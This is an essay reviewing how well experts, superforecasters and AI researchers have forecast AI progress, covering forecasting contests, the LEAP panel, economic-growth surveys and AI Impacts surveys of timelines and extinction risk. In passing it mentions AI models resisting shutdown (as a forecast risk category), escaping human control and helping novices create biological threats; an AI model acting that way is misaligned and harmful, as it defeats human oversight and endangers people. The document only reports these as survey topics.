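Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, had already run a contest that dealt almost entirely with AI. In 2021 he commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two were MATH and MMLU; the others tested whether systems could recognise actions in videos and classify images altered to fool them. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a forecasting platform, and competed for $5,000 in prizes on each benchmark.

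In the first year, AI systems did far better on MATH and MMLU than the forecasters had thought likely, with a best score of 50.3% on MATH. Steinhardt wrote in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that he and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress. When his group first released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

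Hypermind's forecasting interface may have caused part of the error. In a comment on *AI Forecasting One Year In*, one contestant complained that it limited how much uncertainty people could express. He thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% range with a better interface, but he was fairly sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

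A comment on the same post offers a more technical explanation. When the contestants made their forecasts, the only published MATH results came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models. Those results did not use two methods that later improved scores: having a model write out its reasoning step by step, and having it answer many times and taking the most common answer. A researcher already developing these methods would have had good reason to expect a jump in scores, but most machine-learning researchers were not working on them. If technical knowledge helps with this kind of forecast, much of the help may come from knowing about unpublished work.

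After the first year's surprise, Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU in July 2022. A year later he compared them with forecasts from Hypermind, the XPT and the Metaculus crowd. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress the most. By the second year machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, while superforecasters still underestimated progress.

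This suggests that people with technical knowledge adjusted faster after being wrong, as one would expect if they understood why they had been wrong. But the comparison covers only two benchmarks in one year. Its most successful technical forecaster had organised the contest, and he did no better than the Metaculus crowd, which anyone can join. The review calls Hypermind's forecasters "superforecasters", but they did not come from Good Judgment, so we may not be able to infer much from their errors about the generalists in the XPT.

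### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, after AI had surprised forecasters for several years, the website AI Digest asked people to predict how it would develop during 2025. Most of the 421 participants found the survey through social media or AI Digest's newsletter, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

About 73% of them said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters saw a greater than 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

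| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
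| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a human expert scores 1. The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, slightly too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on OSWorld and Cybench. This was a good result compared with the XPT, where forecasters had underestimated benchmark after benchmark, but the task was also easier because forecasters were looking one year ahead rather than two or three. Some forecasters also had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had already raised the best FrontierMath score to 24%.

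Respondents were worse at forecasting AI's effects outside the benchmarks. Even this enthusiastic group expected only about half the revenue that the three companies reached. The survey's starting figure was partly out of date, but that explains only some of the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern about technology, expecting about three times as many Americans to name it as the country's biggest problem as actually did.

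The organisers also asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk levels it gives its models. The median forecaster put the chance at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy (a model's ability to do things like resist shutdown), and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three levels went up. The forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. The levels depend partly on OpenAI's own judgment, so forecasters had to predict the company's policy as well as its technology.

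OpenAI's "high" level for biology applied if a model could help an expert develop a novel threat or help someone with basic training create a known kind of threat. Many forecasters argued that it would be hard for a model to develop truly novel threats. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that but wrong about how much models could help beginners, and that help alone was enough to meet the definition.

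Specialists made a similar mistake in *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a July 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute of how biology experts and superforecasters judged the risk from large language models. According to Epoch AI's summary, both groups drastically underestimated how much the models could help. A forecaster has to know both the biology and how well current models can explain the hard steps in making a pathogen. A biologist or superforecaster who last tried a chatbot a year earlier might be badly wrong about what the models can explain.

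### Who came closest

The AI Digest results don't separate technical from non-technical forecasters, and the survey had no separate panel of superforecasters. It therefore shows that a group with a lot of AI experience can predict benchmarks fairly well, but not that the experience was the reason.

Some of the people who did best may have succeeded by combining subject knowledge with forecasting skill, which a contest between "experts" and "superforecasters" tends to hide. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third. Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, came 14th. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, its staff members Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo came tenth, 16th and 41st out of 413 ranked entrants, although Kokotajlo was eighth among the 138 people who answered before o3. All five spend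 much of their time making or studying forecasts, and several specialise in AI.

The AI Futures Project helped run the survey. Eli Lifland, another member of its staff, decided how questions resolved and chose the scoring method, so he kept his own name off the leaderboard.

### Knowledge or optimism

XPT participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The AI questions then resolved during a period of very fast progress that beat almost everyone's expectations. An expert with high expectations would have scored well whether they understood why models were improving or were simply excited about AI.

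The four XPT outcomes also give us less evidence than four independent successes would, because all of them depended on better language models. Anyone who underestimated progress on MATH would probably underestimate it on the Olympiad too. Epoch AI notes that scores on the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey also rise together, perhaps because they measure much the same ability. The experts may have done better only because they underestimated progress in language models by less.

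Some evidence suggests that accuracy depended on more than optimism about AI progress. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, though the difference was not significant. The three AI Futures forecasters did worst, relative to other entrants, on benchmarks where they had expected too much progress. So by 2025 forecasters could lose points by being too optimistic. But nearly everyone in the survey was optimistic by ordinary standards, so we can learn little from it about how they would compare with a typical superforecaster.

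Worry about AI doesn't seem to explain the experts' short-term forecasts either. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the XPT participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The tournament's extinction forecasts remain unscored, and participants' short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to their views on extinction risk.

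A better test of whether AI specialists know more than generalists, or are only more optimistic, would include questions on which the specialists expected less progress, or a period of slower progress. The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030 and covers some of AI's wider effects, including the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work and the share of US output that comes from software. Experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and superforecasters gave 1%.

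## Panels that compare computer scientists, economists and generalists

The XPT put people who build AI and people who study its effects in one group, so it could not show whether the builders forecast AI better. The organisers' next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), is large enough for comparisons between professions. It began in June 2025 and will survey its members every month for three years. The Forecasting Research Institute gives this breakdown of the panel for the first three surveys.

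| Group | Members | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions |
| AI industry staff | 76 | 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| AI policy staff | 119 | Mostly from think tanks and research groups, such as Brookings and RAND |
| Superforecasters | 60 | Recruited for their past accuracy |
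| General public | 1,400 | Americans, many of them keen participants in earlier studies |

The first four groups make up the 339 "experts". Most of the people with technical expertise are probably among the computer scientists and industry staff. But only 20 of the industry staff work at the five leading companies, so we can't learn much from the panel about engineers at frontier laboratories.

### Four professions with similar beliefs

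LEAP's most direct finding about technical expertise is that all four professions made similar forecasts. The institute compared each pair of professions on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20 at the institute's threshold. The institute concluded that the professions did not differ systematically.

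That conclusion seems reasonable, although 32 is somewhat more than 20. The same people answered many related questions, so chance differences would tend to cluster. The test could also have missed modest differences, because each professional group had only 68 to 119 members and their answers varied a lot. But the test does not support the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI and people at AI companies are optimistic.

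Individual experts disagreed much more than the professions did, so a forecaster's profession does little to predict their forecasts. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Another quarter gave 30% or less. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

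Groups with similar beliefs may still differ in accuracy. If ten computer scientists all give an event a 30% chance, while five economists give it 10% and another five give it 50%, both groups average 30%. But if the event happens, the computer scientists' average Brier score is 0.49 and the economists' is 0.53, which is slightly worse. Agreement across dozens of questions could also hide an advantage on the few where technical knowledge matters most, and four professions that agree can all be wrong in the same direction. The institute plans to score the professions separately as questions resolve, which would be a much better test.

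### How the generalists differed

Superforecasters' predictions were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of cases. Superforecasters expected less progress than the experts in 26% of cases and more in 4%. For example, the median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of US rideshare trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. The exception was drug discovery, where superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

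Superforecasters therefore seem to have differed from the experts more than the professions differed from each other. This contrast is partly statistical, because small differences are easier to detect when all 339 experts count as one group.

The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of cases. The experts expected much less progress than the leaders of AI companies had publicly predicted.

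### Mistaking a vote share for a probability

LEAP asked its panellists to predict what percentage of its members would say, at the end of 2030, that a slow, moderate or rapid scenario best matched what had happened in AI. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The average prediction for that scenario was 23%. The institute announced this prominent result as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the survey had not asked for that probability.

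A panellist could answer 23% because they are sure that 23% of members will choose the rapid scenario, or because they see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Only the second answer is close to a probability of rapid progress. Some respondents probably didn't notice the difference, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread the question.

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out the problem, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected both its report and the forum version of its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. According to the corrected report, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute's researchers defended asking experts to predict the panel's verdict because a vote gives them an answer they can score. That is a good reason, but asking directly about probability would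 have told readers more about what experts believe.

A separate criticism was that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Someone who expected less had to choose "slow" as the closest match. The wording may also have made fast progress seem more normal. These problems affect one of the 18 questions in the first three surveys, so they barely weaken the comparison of professions.

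### The first results

Many of LEAP's questions are about the end of 2026, but we can already judge some of the forecasts because the best score on a benchmark cannot fall. On 24 October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had joined the panel the previous year, compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened. He concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that experts had underestimated progress, but by less than superforecasters and the public had. The table combines his figures with LEAP's own. All group forecasts are medians.

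| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd 32%; most panellists were less optimistic | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Experts 14% | 33% or 53%, depending on the source |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 hours, public 3 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 |

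The LEAP panel's largest error was on FrontierMath. Most of the panel expected the best score to be below 40% at the end of 2026, but Todd says it had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. That score matches Epoch AI's figure and what AI Digest's respondents had predicted.

LiveCodeBench Pro tests AI on difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed in December 2025, the institute noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% on the hard problems from the third quarter of 2025. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025 but doesn't name the problem set in his text. The benchmark's problems change over time, so his figure and the institute's may come from different sets.

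The set the institute used is also very small. A reader who commented on its post noted that there were only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the four best models at the time of the survey had solved one each. The experts' 14% therefore meant they expected AI to solve about two problems. They were too cautious by either source's figure, since the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher. But on a 15-problem set, a good forecast and a bad one differ by only a few problems.

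The third measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours can usually complete tasks that take a human expert three hours, although the model may finish much faster.

The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when LEAP asked about it on 20 April 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd dates this milestone to April. The result already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and was close to those of the other two groups.

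Superforecasters were slightly closer than experts on this measure, so Todd's ranking of the groups doesn't hold on every question. His comparison also can't show whether computer scientists did better than economists, because he treats the experts as a single group. As with the XPT's AI questions, the errors are not independent.

Todd thinks his early forecasts were too low because he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older trend, and he often chose a number halfway between. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If they grow by a constant proportion, a rise from 2% to 4% suggests a later rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Avoiding either mistake takes some familiarity with the data, but probably not the ability to train a model.

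The panel's forecasts about mathematics may also prove too cautious. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. OpenAI claimed a solution to one of these problems in September 2026, but Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. If the proof holds up, the median expert will have been right that this was more likely than not, but AI will have done it 14 years before the deadline.

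Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd says that most of them expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and that there haven't been any. So far the panel's clearest errors have been about what AI can do and how much AI companies earn. None of these results tests LEAP's forecasts about catastrophe.

### Superforecasters move ahead of the experts

By spring 2026, superforecasters had come to expect faster AI progress than experts did on some questions. LEAP asked when a model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

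The same survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% chance that most LEAP members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, superforecasters expected this agreement in 2047 and experts in 2050. This question again depends on the panel's opinion, but respondents gave a probability directly.

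Superforecasters had also raised their forecasts of AI's overall effect on society more than experts had. LEAP uses a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters still expected a slightly smaller effect, but the gap had roughly halved.

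The experts' forecasts for METR's time horizon are hard to reconcile. They expected it to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months, doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate it would pass eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert said 2030. Some experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, or they may not have checked one answer against the other. The superforecasters' answer of 2028 fits their own short-term forecast much better. If the superforecasters are right, the reason may be skill with numbers rather than knowledge of AI.

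### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

Whether AI becomes transformative depends on how the economy responds as well as on what the models can do. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tried to separate disagreement about the economy from disagreement about the models. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Of the AI specialists, 27 came from industry and 25 from policy organisations, so many may not have had technical expertise. The survey took eight hours on average, and although experts were paid $100 an hour, only about 3% of those invited completed it. Those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

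Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, using scenarios much like LEAP's. They then forecast the US economy, first taking everything into account and then assuming each scenario in turn. The table shows their median forecasts of annual economic growth.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid |
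|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups' overall forecasts for the next few years were almost identical. They differed most about the long-run effects of rapid AI progress, from which AI specialists expected considerably more economic growth than economists did. Even in this scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expected growth that would have been ordinary in the decades after the Second World War. Economists most often explained this by slow and uneven adoption, pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to have their full effect.

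Two people's forecasts of economic growth can differ because they disagree about how fast AI will progress or about how that progress will affect the economy. Suppose Alice and Bob both expect 6% growth if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it isn't. Alice gives rapid progress a 50% chance and Bob gives it 10%, so she expects 4% growth on average and he expects 2.4%, entirely because they disagree about AI progress. If they instead both gave rapid progress a 20% chance, but Alice thought it would bring 10% growth and Bob thought it would bring 3%, they would disagree only about its economic effects.

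Real forecasters disagree about both, and each is also unsure of their own forecast. Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition to measure how much each of these contributes to the spread of the forecasts. They fitted a range of possible growth rates to each person's low, middle and high forecasts, pooled these ranges, and divided the total variance (a measure of spread) into four parts. These are the results for the economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–29.

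| Source of the variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given pace of AI progress | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the pace of AI progress | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the pace of AI progress | 0.3% |

Most of the variance came from economists being unsure of their own forecasts. Their disagreements with each other were almost entirely about what AI would do to the economy. Results for other economic measures showed the same pattern. Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in a 2025 review of growth forecasts, writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

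The 0.3% figure is so small partly because these economists thought rapid AI progress would add only about one percentage point to annual growth. The middle half of them gave rapid progress a chance of between about 7% and 20%, and moving from 7% to 20% would raise someone's overall growth forecast by little more than 0.1 points. For someone who thought rapid progress would bring 30% growth, the same move would raise it by nearly four points. In a sample with many people like that, disagreement about the pace of AI would matter much more. Karger and colleagues could therefore be right about the economists they surveyed, and Cunningham about the wider debate, which includes people who expect explosive growth.

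The scenarios may also have hidden some disagreement about AI. Each one combined progress in research, coding, creative work and robotics, so two economists who both assumed rapid progress could have been imagining AI systems with quite different abilities. The decomposition would count any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small, because respondents who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. They also suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

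LEAP gave its own panel a shorter version of this survey in February 2026. The panelists thought rapid AI progress was more likely than the original respondents had, but made similar economic forecasts. This fits the idea that people can change their minds about AI without changing their economic forecasts much.

The same survey found a possible difference between technical and non-technical experts. The median computer scientist gave rapid AI progress a 15% chance, slightly less than the median economist's 20%. But if it happened, computer scientists expected annual economic growth of 5% in 2025–29, while economists, who know more about growth, expected 3%. Only about 50 people from each profession answered, and forecasts varied widely within each group, so the difference may not be reliable. Actual growth up to 2030 can show which profession was closer only if AI progress is rapid.

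## Surveys of AI researchers

LEAP's 76 computer scientists are too few to represent AI researchers. AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has asked much larger groups of published researchers nearly identical questions four times since 2016.

The main timing question in the AI Impacts survey asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other respondents, chosen at random, are asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table shows the year by which each group as a whole gave a 50% chance of this happening.

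| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | Late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026. The answers therefore predate the benchmark results of 2025 and 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake.

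The date for every task barely moved between 2016 and 2022. It then came about 12 years closer in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. (*Thousands of AI Authors* calls the change 13 years, which implies 2060 for the 2022 round, while AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives 2059.)

Analysts calculate these dates from three points that each respondent gives, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. They fit a smooth curve to each person's points, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that some of the curves fit badly, but that this hardly affects the overall result. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. The method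 of averaging the curves and the choice of which question to report matter more. When Adamczewski combined the two questions and took medians, the 2023 answers gave a 50% date of 2073 instead of 2047.

He also thought a single date hid too much of the disagreement among experts. In his analysis, the median expert in 2023 gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048, but a quarter of experts gave it less than 1% and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

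### How the wording changes the date

In 2024, the date AI researchers forecast for machines being able to do every occupation was 56 years later than the date they forecast for machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It should be no later, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the occupations question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a long delay. But the survey's definition requires only that machines could be built to do the work, and AI Impacts told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption.

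The questions also differed in other ways. *Thousands of AI Authors* notes that only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Imagining a robot surgeon may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. AI Impacts does not claim to know which explanation is right.

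The dates also depend on whether respondents are asked for a year or a probability. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how many years it would take for a milestone to reach a given probability, and the other half how probable the milestone was within a given number of years. The median answer in the first group was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task within 20 years. The median answer in the second group was a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40.

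AI researchers as a group gave different dates depending on how the question was worded. AI Impacts randomly assigned each version to different people, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the groups should have held similar views. A researcher with a working model of AI progress might estimate how fast computing power and algorithms are improving and how much improvement full automation needs, and should then reach roughly the same date under any wording. Many respondents probably answered off the cuff, as Karnofsky suspected, and the wording influenced what they thought about. Some may have had a careful model, but the published dates combine their answers with everyone else's.

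Changes between survey rounds are more informative, because the wording stayed almost the same. The dates for tasks and occupations have both become much earlier since 2022, so researchers now seem to expect faster progress. Smaller changes are less reliable evidence. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks became two years earlier while the date for occupations became more than 25 years later.

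Adamczewski found evidence that the figures for tasks, which give the earlier date, had been reported far more widely than those for occupations, so newspaper readers rarely see that the two are inconsistent.

### Milestones that have arrived

AI Impacts also asks about narrower achievements, and we can now check some of those forecasts. The 2016 forecasts in this table come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on that year's survey.

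| Milestone | Round | 50% chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | 2016 | About 2022 | Not achieved by then |
| Translate as well as an amateur fluent in both languages | 2016 | 2024 | Arguably achieved by 2023 for widely spoken languages |
| Write a high-school essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | Achieved in 2022–23, with ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
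| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2016 | About 2050 | Achieved in 2025, on a developer's own test |
| Download and fine-tune a language model without help | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | Achieved by about 2025, by coding agents |

The Putnam forecast was the least accurate. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to take about 34 years to reach that milestone, but it took nine. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper, on which the best student scored 90.

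A 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whether or not the milestone arrives in time, so we have to judge such forecasts together. If a group is well calibrated, about half of its milestones should arrive by their 50% dates. Four of these five arrived early, but that count overstates the researchers' pessimism because a milestone forecast for 2050, for example, can already have arrived early but can't yet be late. Of the three milestones whose dates have passed or fall this year, two arrived in time, about what good calibration would produce.

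The researchers seem to have been worse at predicting which abilities would come first. In 2016 they expected machines to fold laundry nearly three decades before matching the best students in the Putnam math competition, but machines may well have reached the Putnam milestone first. The researchers answered a year before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so knowing how the best systems of 2016 worked was of limited help in predicting what later systems would do well. AI Impacts did not ask non-specialists the same questions, so we can't tell whether people without technical training would have done worse.

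The 2023 respondents also gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch and create a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new one. Coding agents can probably build such a website already. Whether a song counts as indistinguishable depends largely on who is listening and how carefully.

The 2024 respondents may have made another large error about mathematics. They gave AI a 50% chance of solving a major open mathematical problem by about 2054, but OpenAI claimed to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem 21 months after they answered. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) also reported that people were using AI to answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades, though those questions were not necessarily major ones.

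The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium prizes, requires a solution to be published and to stand for at least two years before it considers an award. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), based on answers from more than 260 early-career mathematicians in September and early October, calls the previous couple of months "exhausting". Their reaction is evidence that the profession takes AI seriously, but not evidence about whether OpenAI's proof is correct. If the proof is correct, the date that AI researchers forecast was 28 years too late.

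### Extinction or disempowerment

AI Impacts also asks how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The second outcome could leave billions of people alive, so the answers are not estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone. In 2024 the median answer was 10%. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority of respondents gave very large probabilities.

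Portfolio also gives pooled results for three versions of the question, which 1,489 people answered. Of these respondents, 51% put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% a year later, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Researchers had become somewhat more worried, though the doubling overstates the change. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few people change their minds. Of the pooled respondents, 51% answered 10% or above, so the median would have fallen below 10% if slightly more than 1% of respondents had said 5% instead.

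AI researchers also disagree widely about existential risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) analyses 1,321 researchers' answers to what appears to be the 2023 survey. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The paper also reports 241 language models' answers to the same question, and the middle 90% of those ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models' closer agreement is weak evidence about the actual risk, because they learned from much the same text, which probably included news reports of these surveys.

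Smaller polls have found a similar spread. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely an AI catastrophe was before 2050, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University said 60–80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others thought the risk was low, and some said nobody knew enough to give a number. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten of 103 AI researchers polled by Cybernews in October 2026 saw at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century.

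Researchers who give extinction a noticeable probability don't necessarily worry about it most. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write any answer. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% said that AI helping to spread false information was a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Of the respondents, 34% would feel most optimistic if AI progress were faster over the next five years, and 34% if it were slower.

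The answers about risk show some signs of the same problem as those about timelines. In 2023, one version of the risk question covered only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. These are a subset of all AI-caused catastrophes, so their probability should be no higher, but the median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the general version.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* emphasises the agreement between versions instead. Everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, and the median answer was at least 5% for each of four wordings. This agreement is good evidence that the typical respondent did not consider the risk negligible, but much weaker evidence for a figure of 5% rather than 10%. It also doesn't show whether the respondents are right.

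### Knowing AI and knowing the arguments

Field's 2025 survey helps explain why people with similar technical training can disagree so much. Many AI experts know little about the standard arguments for AI risk, as the figures on "instrumental convergence" showed. Field also found that the experts least worried about catastrophe tended to be the least familiar with safety concepts. His respondents fell into two broad camps, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that might escape their control.

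Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may read more about them. Field surveyed people once and did not teach them the arguments, so his data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Most of AI Impacts' respondents are probably in the same position as Field's. *Thousands of AI Authors* acknowledges that few of them had thought at length about the long-term effects of AI. The 10% median therefore comes from technical experts, most of whom have not studied the question closely.

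### Who becomes an AI researcher and who replies

People who expect AI to achieve a lot are more likely to make a career of it, which could lead researchers to forecast transformative AI sooner than equally knowledgeable outsiders would. People who consider AI deadly may avoid the field or join it to work on safety, so the effect on risk estimates is harder to predict.

Academic culture, by contrast, pushes researchers toward later dates. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, describes how the field became wary of predictions after the "AI winters", periods when it had a bad reputation for promising too much. Academics are still rather cautious, but few can now name a specific task that they feel sure AI won't manage soon. Some even agree that AI will soon surpass people at every mental task, yet seem to live as they did before. These views are hard to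 reconcile with a date of 2098 for full automation, unless physical work accounts for most of the delay.

About nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invites don't reply. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace 2024), one reader argued that researchers who were unconcerned about AI might not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. The safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that this effect was unlikely to be large. The invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI and didn't mention risk, and he said he would be surprised if worried people had been even twice as likely to answer.

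In the 2024 round, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of disaster, but this could overstate concern in the field if those researchers were more likely to reply. If they were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up 34% of all the researchers invited, and if they were three times as likely, 26%. In either case the median would be below 10%, but a large minority of the field would still be seriously worried.

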